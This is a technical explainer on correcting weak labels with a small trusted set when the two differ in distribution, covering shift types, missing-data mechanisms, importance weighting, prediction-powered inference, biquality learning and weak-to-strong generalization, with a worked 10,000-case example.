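# Distribution mismatch between trusted labels and the weakly labeled data they correct

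## What goes wrong when trusted labels come from easier cases?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as X-rays with diagnoses or bank transfers marked as fraudulent or honest. Reliable labels are expensive, so many projects use two datasets. The *weakly labeled pool* is large, and its labels come from a source that often errs (the *weak labeler*), such as a hurried worker, a hand-written rule, a small model or an AI judge. The *trusted set* is small, and its labels, also called gold labels, are assumed to be correct. Practitioners compare weak labels with gold labels on the trusted set to learn how the weak labeler errs, then apply what they find to the whole pool. They may use a single error rate, a table of how often each true label turns into each weak label (a *transition matrix*), or a second model that predicts which weak labels are correct.

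Distribution mismatch means that the trusted set and the weakly labeled pool contain different kinds of cases, or the same kinds in different proportions. A correction fitted to the trusted set may then be wrong for the pool. Trusted sets often contain too many easy cases because people prefer to check those. Weak labelers also do better on easy cases, so the error rate measured on the trusted set is too low for the pool.

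*Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) gives fraud detection and cyber security as typical settings for combining trusted and untrusted labels. A specialist has to do forensic work to settle each label, so experts label a small part of the data and hand-written rules label the rest. The paper treats the trusted set as the distribution of interest and adjusts the untrusted data towards it. But for a user who wants to know about the weakly labeled pool, a trusted set of easier cases is the wrong target, however good its labels are.

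Many correction methods assume that the trusted and weakly labeled data come from the same distribution. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) estimated a transition matrix from a small trusted set and used it to train a classifier on the untrusted rest. The method worked even when most of the untrusted labels were wrong. But they drew the trusted examples from the same dataset before corrupting the remaining labels, so the two sets matched by construction. In *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2020) describe another method, which weights each weakly labeled example by how well its label fits the trusted data. This method also requires the inputs to have the same distribution in both sets.

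### Weak-to-strong generalization

AI safety researchers study a version of this arrangement. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, which help only where the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check. To study the problem before such models existed, the team at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the strong model on true labels as a ceiling for comparison.

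If the student beats its teacher, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

With a teacher at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

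On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to correct than errors scattered evenly over the data. They called a related problem *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which the supervisor labels an easy subset reliably and leaves the hard examples unlabeled.

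The original experiments drew the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data from one distribution. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained the weak teacher on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, then trained and tested the student on ImageNet-C, which contains images degraded in 19 ways. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of degradation. The teacher had learned from correct labels, but on clearer images than the student's. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier work to warn that confidently wrong weak labels can entirely destabilize the student's training under distribution shift.

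Measuring PGR also requires its own gold labels, because each of its three accuracies comes from comparing a model's answers with the correct ones. A researcher who has gold labels only for easy test cases can measure PGR only on easy cases.

### Notation, and the kinds of mismatch

In this section, x is everything recorded about a case, y is its true label, ỹ is its weak label, and u is its unrecorded difficulty. The *selection indicator* S is 1 if the case received a trusted label and 0 otherwise. The *selection mechanism* is the rule, known or unknown, that determines S. Plain P refers to the pool, and P(… | S=1) refers to the trusted set.

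*Covariate shift* means that the distribution of inputs differs (P(x | S=1) ≠ P(x)) while the relation between input and truth stays the same (P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x)). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of distinguishing cats from dogs, with photographs in the training set and cartoons in the test set. The proportions of picture types change, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same.

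In the reverse case, *label shift*, the true labels occur in different proportions, P(y | S=1) ≠ P(y), but the inputs belonging to each label have the same distribution, P(x | y, S=1) = P(x | y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, because more people have pneumonia, though the disease looks the same on an X-ray. They also prove that under label shift, a predictor that is a fixed function of x keeps the same error rates within each true class. Its overall error rate can still change because the class proportions have changed.

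Choosing between these two assumptions takes outside knowledge. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in the setting it studies, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues offer a causal rule of thumb, which they credit to earlier work. Label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the label. If a cough is the only recorded symptom, for example, an epidemic raises the chance of pneumonia given a cough, but a covariate-shift correction would wrongly hold that chance constant.

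The definition of the label can also change, so that P(y | x, S=1) ≠ P(y | x). This is called *concept shift*. The textbook's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies across the United States. Gold labels written under outdated guidelines have the same problem.

A correction also needs the weak labeler to make errors at the same rate in the trusted sample as in the weakly labeled data. A *change in the weak labeler's error rate* means that P(ỹ | y, S=1) ≠ P(ỹ | y). Jeon and colleagues mention a radiologist who knows one type of scan and misreads scans from another machine. If the file records the machine, an analyst can estimate a separate error rate for each one. A crowd worker who recognizes test questions and slows down for them is a worse case, because the same input would get a better label during the check than in ordinary work. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision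 under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most existing approaches assume a stable pattern of label noise.

The remaining terms describe how cases came to be checked. Statisticians developed them for missing data, and here the missing item is the gold label. Labels are *missing at random* (MAR) if checking depended only on recorded information: P(S=1 | x, ỹ, y, u) = P(S=1 | x, ỹ). Despite the name, MAR allows very uneven checking. A tax office that audits half of all high-income returns and a tenth of the others satisfies it, because income is on the form. Labels are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if checking still depends on the true label, or on unrecorded causes of it, after accounting for everything on record. For example, an inspector who picks returns based on unrecorded phone calls produces MNAR labels.

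The statistician Donald Rubin introduced MAR in 1976, and *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) traces the variants that followed. The definition above concerns independence between variables, as in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), which adopted that form partly because nobody can test Rubin's version. In the noisy-label literature, the 2020 survey by Nodet and colleagues uses "at random" differently, to describe label errors that depend only on the class.

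Selection that depends only on the input x produces covariate shift, while selection that depends only on the label y produces label shift. Label shift is therefore a form of missing not at random (MNAR), but one that is unusually easy to correct.

*Overlap*, finally, means that every kind of case in the pool had some chance of being checked: P(S=1 | x) > 0 for every x that occurs there. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy comparison group. A classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet. According to the textbook, conventional methods were unlikely to correct this mismatch. Reweighting the students' samples cannot make up for the missing data on healthy older men.

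### How a trusted set becomes easy

Trusted labels can end up coming from easier cases without anyone intending it. A manager who sends cases to experts will naturally choose ones the experts can settle, such as an arithmetic problem with a known answer or a program that comes with tests. Cost also favors easy cases. If a hard case takes a specialist a day and an easy one takes ten minutes, a fixed budget buys far more easy labels, and anyone with a target number of labels to meet has a reason to pick easy cases.

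Dropping disputed cases to improve label quality can skew a random sample toward easy cases. Suppose the sample is 70% easy, three experts label every case, and the project keeps only unanimous verdicts. If the experts agree on 95% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, about 90% of the remaining cases are easy. Jeon and colleagues explicitly use agreement as a marker of easiness. They start the student's training on examples where all the weak models give the same prediction, then move on to the full data.

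Old benchmarks are another source of trusted labels. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people already gather trusted data for validation and test sets, which makes it easy to reuse. But a benchmark built years ago for weaker systems may well be easier than the data a project now wants to label.

### A pool of 10,000 cases

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 cases, 70% are easy and 30% are hard. The weak labeler mislabels 5% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones. The user doesn't know any of these figures and checks 500 cases.

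| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Expected wrong weak labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 7,000 | 3,000 | 350 + 1,350 = 1,700 | 17% |
| Trusted set, 90% easy | 450 | 50 | 22.5 + 22.5 = 45 | 9% |
| Trusted set, all easy | 500 | 0 | 25 | 5% |

The weak labeler has not changed between the rows, and neither have the gold labels. Only the mix of cases differs.

A user who accepts weak labels with less than 10% error would accept this pool on either trusted set. If the user expected 900 wrong labels and paid reviewers to search until they had found that many, 800 would remain. With the all-easy estimate, the reviewers would stop at 500 and leave 1,200. Checking more cases of the same kind would make the user more confident in an estimate that is too low by almost half. The usual 95% interval around 9% runs from about 6.5% to 11.5% with 500 cases and narrows to roughly 8.2% to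 9.8% with 5,000.

If the weak labeler's error rate is estimated from easier cases, any error in that estimate carries over into corrections that use it. Suppose the labels are yes or no, the truth is "yes" for 20% of easy and hard cases alike, and the weak labeler is equally likely to mislabel a true "yes" and a true "no". With a true error rate of 17%, it will label 30.2% of the pool "yes". The standard correction subtracts the error rate e from that share and divides by 1 − 2e. Using the true rate gives the correct 20%, but an underestimate of 9% gives 25.9% and one of 5% gives 28%, so most of the bias remains in both cases.

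The user may also pick the wrong labeler. Suppose a second labeler errs on 10% of easy cases and 15% of hard ones. Its error rate over the pool is 11.5%, compared with 17% for the first labeler. But on the trusted set, which is 90% easy cases, the second labeler's error rate is 10.5% and the first's is 9%, so the user would pick the first.

How much of this the user can correct depends on whether difficulty is recorded and whether the trusted set includes hard cases. If difficulty is recorded in x, the 90%-easy set satisfies missing at random (MAR), and the user can increase the weight of its 50 hard cases until they make up 30% of the total. If difficulty is only part of the unrecorded u, the same 500 labels are missing not at random (MNAR), and the user sees a 9% error rate with no column to split it by. The all-easy set contains no hard cases, so its 5% error rate is compatible with any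 error rate on them.

| Mismatch | What can in principle repair it | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Importance weights, which make under-represented trusted cases count more | Overlap, and a record of the features that differ |
| Label shift | An estimate of the pool's true label proportions from the weak labels | Every label present in the trusted set, and a weak labeler whose outputs distinguish the labels |
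| Change in the weak labeler's error rate | Separate error rates for each recorded group | Trusted cases in every group, and weak labels made under ordinary working conditions |
| Concept shift | New gold labels | Experts who apply the pool's definition |
| MAR selection | Weighting or modeling by the recorded causes of selection | Overlap, and a complete record of those causes |
| MNAR selection | An added assumption about the selection mechanism, or a fresh random draw | Outside knowledge, or experts able to label whatever the draw contains |
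| No overlap | Gold labels for the missing kinds of case | Some way of checking them; otherwise the user must extrapolate |

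## Can trusted cases be reweighted to represent the pool?

If the files record difficulty, the user can reweight the trusted set, which is 90% easy, to match the hypothetical pool, which is 70% easy. Each hard case then counts 0.30/0.10 = 3 times, and each easy case counts 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 times. The trusted set contains about 22.5 wrong weak labels among the easy cases and about 22.5 among the hard ones, so the weighted number of errors is 22.5 × 0.78 + 22.5 × 3 ≈ 85. This is 17% of the 500 cases, which matches the pool's true error rate.

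The factors 0.78 and 3 are *importance weights*. In general, the weight of a trusted case with recorded features x is

w(x) = p_pool(x) / p_trusted(x)

where p_pool(x) is the share of the pool with those features and p_trusted(x) is their share of the trusted set.

### Why the weights work

Let ℓ be any number the user wants to average over the pool. It could be 1 when the weak label is wrong and 0 when it is right, or it could be the training loss of a model. The pool average of ℓ is the *risk*. The user can only compute ℓ on trusted cases, where the true label is available, and takes the weighted average there:

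weighted trusted average
= Σₓ p_trusted(x) · w(x) · E[ℓ | x, S=1]
= Σₓ p_pool(x) · E[ℓ | x, S=1]
= Σₓ p_pool(x) · E[ℓ | x]
= risk over the pool

The second line follows from the first by cancelling p_trusted(x). The proof needs overlap for this step, because the first line has no term for a kind of case without trusted examples.

The next step replaces E[ℓ | x, S=1] with E[ℓ | x], which requires covariate shift. When ℓ compares weak labels with true ones, this step also requires the weak labeler to err equally often on checked and unchecked cases with the same record. Every case has a weak label, so the user can include it in x, which helps if reviewers chose cases partly by their weak labels.

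The weight is also an inverse probability. By Bayes' rule, w(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x), the overall chance of being checked divided by the chance for cases like x. Reviewers checked 5% of all cases, including 450 of the 7,000 easy ones (6.4%) and 50 of the 3,000 hard ones (1.7%), so the weights are again 0.78 and 3. If the user drew the trusted cases by a known rule, the user already has these probabilities.

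The standard reference for this weight is *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (Shimodaira, 2000). When a model has the wrong form and there is enough data, weighting by the ratio of population density to sample density brings the model's predicted distribution closest to the true one. Shimodaira noted that survey statisticians already used this estimator.

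Weights are useful when the model is wrong because it is too simple to describe every kind of case at once. Suppose the user models the weak labeler with a single error rate, when the rate actually depends on difficulty. That model gives 9% without weights and 17% with them. A model with one rate for easy cases and another for hard ones would give 5% and 45% with or without weights, and averaging those rates over the pool's mix of easy and hard cases also gives 17%.

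Economists call this problem *sample selection bias*. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, restated it for machine learning and studied how it affects several well-known types of classifier. The paper's correction is particularly useful for evaluating classifiers, a task similar to measuring a weak labeler's error rate.

### Estimating the weights

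With two difficulty levels, the user can calculate the ratio by counting cases and dividing. No two documents or images are the same, so for those inputs the user has to estimate it.

One way is to train a classifier to tell trusted cases from pool cases, using only their features. Its predicted probabilities give the weight:

w(x) = [P(pool | x) / P(trusted | x)] × (number of trusted cases / number of pool cases)

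The example has 450 easy trusted cases and 7,000 easy pool cases, so a good classifier estimates the odds that an easy case comes from the pool as 7,000/450 ≈ 15.6. Multiplying by 500/10,000 gives a weight of 0.78. For hard cases, the odds are 3,000/50 = 60 and the weight is 3. Comparing the trusted set with only the 9,500 unchecked cases gives weights of 0.77 and 3.11, which are the right ones for estimating the error rate among unchecked labels.

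Reweighting needs a classifier with accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking of cases, because the weights are calculated from those probabilities. If the classifier gives a case a 1% chance of being trusted when the true chance is 2%, the case's weight will be about twice as large as it should be. The weights also can't correct for difficulty if the features don't record it.

Another method chooses weights that make the trusted set's feature averages match the pool's, without using the probabilities. Suppose the only feature is a 0/1 mark for "hard", which averages 0.10 in the trusted set and 0.30 in the pool. If the weights must average 1 and be equal for cases with the same mark, the averages match only when hard cases get a weight of 3 and the others get 0.78. *Kernel mean matching* does this for a very large set of features defined by a similarity function (the kernel). It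 also limits the size of any single weight and keeps the average weight close to 1. Nodet and colleagues (2023) point out that the method's memory use grows with the square of the number of cases to be weighted, and its worst-case running time with the cube. They prefer classifiers for this reason, and because classifiers don't require choosing a kernel.

### What the weights cost

Weighting leans heavily on a few cases. In the example, 50 hard cases stand in for 3,000, and if a handful of them happen to be unusual, the estimate moves a lot. A common summary of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

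n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all weights are equal. In the example, it is 500² / (450 × 0.78² + 50 × 3²) ≈ 346, compared with 500 actual labels. It shrinks further if the trusted set contains fewer hard cases.

| Hard cases among 500 trusted | Weight of an easy case | Weight of a hard case | Effective sample size |
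|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 3 | 346 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 6 | 216 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 30 | 53 |

Even 346 is a little too high, because the formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for the weak labeler's results varying most on hard cases, which get the large weights. If the user knows how many of the cases are easy and hard, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, about the same as a random sample of 284 cases would give. Its 95% interval, about 12.6% to 21.4%, is wide but contains the right answer, unlike the interval around the unweighted 9%.

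Liu and Ziebart (2014) argue in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that reweighting is popular because it works with unlimited data, but that it produces large estimation errors when data is limited and selection is strong. They propose instead training a classifier to do well in the worst case.

The usual remedy for large weights is to cap them, which is called *clipping*. If the user caps the weights at 2 and divides by their new total, the effective sample size rises from 346 to 429, but the estimated error rate falls from 17% to 13.9% because clipping gives the easy cases a larger share of the total weight. The user can't tell how far clipping has moved the estimate without the unclipped figure. Clipping makes most sense when a few very large weights come from an unreliable classifier rather than from real differences between the sets.

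### Using the weak labels as well

A weighted average of trusted cases ignores nearly all of the pool. Suppose the user wants to know how many cases in the pool are truly "yes". The pool has 10,000 weak labels, and even poor ones may carry information about that number.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses them. It averages the weak labels over the whole pool, then adds the average amount by which they miss on the trusted set:

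estimate = (average of ỹ over the pool) + (average of y − ỹ over the trusted set)

The original version requires the trusted cases to be a random sample. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to data that are missing at random. For a simple average, the extension weights the trusted cases in the second term.

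In the running example, the truth is "yes" for 20% of both easy and hard cases, and the weak labeler labels 30.2% of the pool "yes". It overstates the share of "yes" by 3 percentage points on easy cases and by 27 on hard ones. Without weights, the average miss in the trusted set is −5.4 points and the estimate is 24.8%. With weights of 0.78 for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, the average miss is −10.2 points and the estimate is the correct 20%. The gold labels alone would also have given 20%, because "yes" happens to be equally common among easy and hard cases, so the unweighted method does worse here than ignoring the weak labels.

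For a random trusted sample, Chen and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

Var(ỹ) / M + Var(y − ỹ) / m

with M pool cases and m trusted ones. The first term is small because M is large. The second depends on how well the weak labels track the truth. If the weak labeler errs on 5% of cases, a random trusted set of 500 gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 from the gold labels alone. With a 17% error rate, the standard error is 1.8 either way, so the weak labels add nothing. The original method can even do slightly worse than the gold labels alone, and several later versions scale the correction to prevent this. The extension by Chen and colleagues comes with a guarantee that, in large samples, it is at least as precise as a weighted analysis of the fully observed cases, however poor the predictions are.

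Statisticians had this estimator before, under the name *augmented inverse-probability weighting*. If N is the size of the pool, π(x) the chance of being checked and m(x) any prediction of the true label, it is

(1/N) Σ [ m(xᵢ) + (Sᵢ / π(xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) ]

with the sum running over the pool. Sᵢ is 0 for unchecked cases, so their missing true labels drop out. Since w(x) equals the overall checking rate divided by π(x), putting the weak label in place of m turns this into the weighted prediction-powered estimate. If π is the same for every case, the weights all equal 1 and the original version comes back.

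The attraction of this form is *double robustness*: the estimate is right on average if either the checking probabilities or the predictions are right. Write π̂ for the user's estimate of the checking probability and μ(x) for the true share of "yes" among cases with features x. The bias is then the pool average of

(π(x)/π̂(x) − 1) · (μ(x) − m(x))

The first factor is zero everywhere if π̂ is correct, and the second is zero everywhere if m is correct. In the unweighted estimate of 24.8%, neither is correct. It uses a 5% chance of being checked for every case, which makes the first factor 0.286 for easy cases and −0.667 for hard ones. The weak labels are off by 3 points on easy cases and 27 points on hard ones. Multiplying the two factors and averaging over all cases gives a bias of 4.8 points.

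A fitted prediction can provide the second kind of protection, but raw weak labels rarely do, since the user is correcting them because they are inaccurate. In the example, when the weak label is "yes", the true label is also "yes" in 83% of easy cases but only 23% of hard ones. When the weak label is "no", the true label is "yes" in about 1% of easy cases and 17% of hard ones. Replacing each weak label with the matching percentage gives an estimate of 20% even if the user leaves every weight at 1. The user should fit these percentages on separate trusted cases, because the theory assumes that the prediction rule comes from outside data.

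The rule also has to stay fixed. Chen and colleagues warn that their assumption becomes less plausible when someone updates the prediction model while it is still filling in the data. This could easily happen with an AI judge accessed through a company's servers. Double robustness also doesn't protect against unrecorded difficulty, which makes both the checking probabilities and the predictions wrong.

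### Weighting the pool towards the trusted set

*Biquality learning* trains a classifier on trusted and untrusted data together. It usually reweights the untrusted cases so that the untrusted data resembles the trusted data, rather than the reverse, and each trusted case keeps a weight of 1.

Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning*, call their algorithm IRBL. It has four steps:

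1. Train a classifier f_T on the trusted set, to estimate the chance of each label given x.
2. Train another classifier f_U on the untrusted set, to estimate the chance of each weak label given x.
3. Give every untrusted case the weight f_T / f_U, using the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to the weak label it carries.
4. Train the final classifier on both sets with these weights.

Suppose a rule has marked a bank transfer as fraud. If f_U gives "fraud" a 50% chance for transfers like this and f_T gives it 10%, the example gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and hardly affects training. If the rule had marked it honest, the weight would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The algorithm uses only where the rule's labels differ from the trusted ones, so it doesn't require a model of how the rule goes wrong.

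The justification is the same change of distribution as before. The full weight would be the joint probability of x and y in the trusted data divided by their joint probability in the untrusted data. Nodet and colleagues assume that both sets have the same p(x), which cancels and leaves only the ratio of label probabilities given x. Their experiments satisfied this assumption because they split each dataset at random before corrupting the untrusted labels. In some tests they spread the errors evenly, and in others they concentrated them near the boundary between classes, where cases are hardest. They report that IRBL beat simple baselines and leading alternatives. The proof needs accurate estimates of both classifiers, and they acknowledge that the trusted classifier is hard to learn when the trusted set is small, and the untrusted classifier is hard to learn when its labels are poor.

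In 2023, Nodet and colleagues dropped the assumption about p(x). Their extension, IRBL2, trains a third classifier to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones, converts its odds into p_trusted(x)/p_pool(x), and multiplies the IRBL weight by this ratio. They also proposed K-PDR, which handles each label separately. For the label "fraud", for example, it compares trusted transfers marked as fraud with untrusted ones marked as fraud and estimates how much more common each kind of transfer is in the trusted set. Both methods require that every combination of x and y in the trusted data can also occur in the untrusted data.

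An easy trusted set meets that requirement. In the running example, the added factor is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 for an easy untrusted case and 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33 for a hard one, so the 3,000 hard cases would count as 1,000. If the trusted set were all easy, the hard cases would get zero weight, and the procedure would train the final classifier on easy cases only, without an error or warning.

The original IRBL weight is the right one for a user who wants to represent the pool, because it corrects the labels without changing the mix of inputs. The trusted cases would then need the weights of 0.78 and 3 instead of 1. But the weight of each hard case depends on f_T, which was trained on only 50 hard examples. If it was trained on none, its predictions for hard cases are guesses, and IRBL will turn them into weights for 3,000 cases.

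### Why weights fade in deep networks

Weighting the training loss of a neural network is less reliable than weighting an average. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained standard networks with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks behaved just like unweighted ones.

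L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the importance weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, although practitioners often treat it as a substitute for L2. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also helps to some extent. The influence of weights derived from the data therefore depends on settings unrelated to the mismatch, and Byrd and Lipton ask how users should choose those settings.

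Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. With the usual loss functions, a network large enough to classify every training example correctly can always reduce the loss further by making its outputs larger, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of its parameters without limit. The loss on an example shrinks roughly like exp(−margin), where the margin measures how far the example is on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying that loss by 256 is equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5, and this fixed shift matters less as the margins grow. For a linear model on data that a straight line can separate, the boundary ends up in the position that maximizes the smallest margin, and the importance weights affect only how fast training gets there.

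If the model can't separate the data, the example weights affect the solution it converges to, because it has to get some examples wrong and the weights determine which errors add most to the loss. This fits Shimodaira's condition that weights matter for models too simple to fit everything.

Vo (2025) re-examined this in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and found mostly the same result. Vo trained an image network to separate cats from dogs, with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three random starts for each weighting. At first, networks with higher weights on dogs labeled more images as dogs. By about the 230th pass through the data, all of them labeled half of the test images as dogs, the correct share. L2 regularization again preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. When Vo made the training set unbalanced, with up to 16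 images of one animal for each image of the other, weighting failed to correct the imbalance, with or without L2.

Vo also tested covariate shift directly, by training networks to tell animals from vehicles while changing the ratio of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks. Weighting brought no visible benefit. But all the networks, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50.3% on the validation images, and guessing would score about 50% on a balanced task. Because the networks hadn't learned the task, this test is weak evidence about whether weighting helps. The evidence that the effect of label weighting fades is much stronger.

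Whether reweighting helps correct weak labels depends on how the weights are used. Reweighting is safe for estimating the 17% error rate, because that involves no training. But a network that learns from 500 trusted cases to predict which weak labels are wrong can probably memorize all 500, and then a weight of 3 on the hard ones may have little effect. Stopping training early or using a strong L2 penalty preserves more of the weights' effect, though the user would have to choose the stopping point with weighted validation data.

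In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) propose *dynamic importance weighting* to address these difficulties. They attribute part of the problem to how the weights are estimated. For complex data such as images, estimating good weights requires good features from a trained network, but training that network properly requires the weights. Training it first without weights produces features suited to the wrong distribution, and they found that these features worked only slightly better than no learned features.

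Their method alternates between the two tasks. It starts with equal weights and trains the network briefly. Then, for each small batch of training examples, it computes the network's losses on the batch and on some validation examples from the target distribution. It uses kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the weighted training losses resemble the validation losses, then updates the network using the weighted training losses. In tests on three image datasets and two types of shift, the method compared favorably with the leading alternatives.

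The validation set has to be a labeled sample from the distribution of interest, which a user with easy gold labels lacks. Using the easy trusted set instead would steer the network towards easy cases, as in IRBL2. Under pure covariate shift, the label part of the ratio cancels, so the user can avoid this problem by estimating weights from inputs alone, which are plentiful in the pool. It is less clear whether frequent updating stops the weights' influence from fading. Xu and colleagues found that when a separate weighting model learns the weights alongside the network, its influence also eventually diminishes.

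### Transferring error rates instead of weights

A user can also avoid weighting the trusted cases. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) use a small audited set only to learn how often the weak labeler is wrong on each kind of input. They then apply those error rates to a large weakly labeled set. Their motivating example is chest X-rays, where software extracts diagnoses from medical records and radiologists verify a small subset.

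Let η(x) be the chance that the true label is "yes" and η̃(x) the chance that the weak label is "yes". Let ρ₊(x) be the rate at which the weak labeler turns a true "yes" into "no", and ρ₋(x) the rate at which it turns a true "no" into "yes". Then

η̃(x) = [1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)] · η(x) + ρ₋(x)

The large set can be used to estimate η̃, which involves only weak labels, and the audited set can be used to estimate the error rates. As long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ stays below 1, the true label is more likely "yes" than "no" whenever η̃(x) exceeds ½ − ½[ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)]. If the weak labeler misses 30% of true "yes" cases and wrongly flags 10% of true "no" cases, the threshold is 40%. An X-ray with a 45% chance of a weak "yes" is then more likely than not to show the disease.

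Since all three quantities are estimates, Zhu and colleagues put a safety margin around the threshold and relabel only the cases outside that margin. For cases inside it, the user either asks experts or lets the algorithm draw a label at random, using the estimated chance of "yes", on each pass through the data.

The method remains valid when the audited cases have a different mix of inputs from the rest, under these conditions:

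- The audited set and the large set cover the same range of inputs.
- At any given input, the weak label has the same chance of being "yes" in both sets.
- At any given input, the weak labeler's two error rates are the same in both sets.
- The inputs are not vanishingly rare in any part of the range.

The proof does not use importance weights, so it needs no upper limit on the density ratio. The explicit error bounds assume matching distributions, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the core of the proof carries over to covariate shift.

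A method without weights still needs hard trusted cases, though. If the error rates are constant within each true class, the expected squared error in estimating them falls in proportion to 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of audited cases. When the rates vary with the input, as they do whenever hard cases have more errors, the bound for neural networks shrinks only in proportion to n₀ raised to the power −2p/[(2p + k)(d + 1)]. Here d is the number of input features, p measures how smooth the error rates are, and k measures how complex they are. With p = 2, k = 2 and ten features, halving the bound would take about 90,000 times as many audited cases. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real error rates may be far easier to learn. But in the running example, the estimate for hard cases would still depend on the same 50 audited cases, however large the pool.

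## What if the trusted set has a different mix of true answers?

Weights based on input features rely on covariate shift, which means the same input is equally likely to be a true "yes" in the trusted set and in the pool. Label shift breaks this condition. Suppose a hospital builds its trusted set from old records, drawing 400 chest X-rays at random from confirmed pneumonia patients and 100 from patients confirmed not to have it. The trusted set is 80% positive, but the pool of 10,000 X-rays is only 50% positive. If the same ambiguous image turned up in both sets, the trusted copy would be more likely to come from a patient with pneumonia, and a weight calculated from the image alone can't account for that difference.

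The weak labeler's error rates in the trusted set can still apply to the weakly labeled data if the hospital calculates them separately for each true label. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the weak labeler marks positive, P(ỹ=1 | y=1). *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative, P(ỹ=0 | y=0). Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8 in both sets.

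| | Trusted set | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| True positives marked positive | 360 of 400 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| True negatives marked positive | 20 of 100 | 1,000 of 5,000 |
| Positive weak labels that are right | 360 of 380 (95%) | 4,500 of 5,500 (82%) |
| Negative weak labels that are right | 80 of 120 (67%) | 4,000 of 4,500 (89%) |

The rates in the first two rows are the same in both sets, but those in the last two differ because they also depend on how common positive cases are. A hospital that applied the 95% figure to the pool's 5,500 positive weak labels would expect about 290 false alarms, but the pool has 1,000.

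### Recovering the pool's true mix

The hospital can use the two stable rates to work out the pool's mix. Let θ be the share of the pool that is truly positive, p the share with a positive weak label, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Positive weak labels come from true positives that the labeler caught and true negatives that it got wrong:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)
p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)
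θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the example, 55% of the pool has a positive weak label, so θ = (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 50%, which is correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If sensitivity and specificity both equal 1 − e, the correction reduces to the earlier rule of subtracting the error rate e and dividing by 1 − 2e.

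The trusted set's own mix doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only the precision of the estimate, so the hospital can choose the mix deliberately. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance as

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²·q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1−q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

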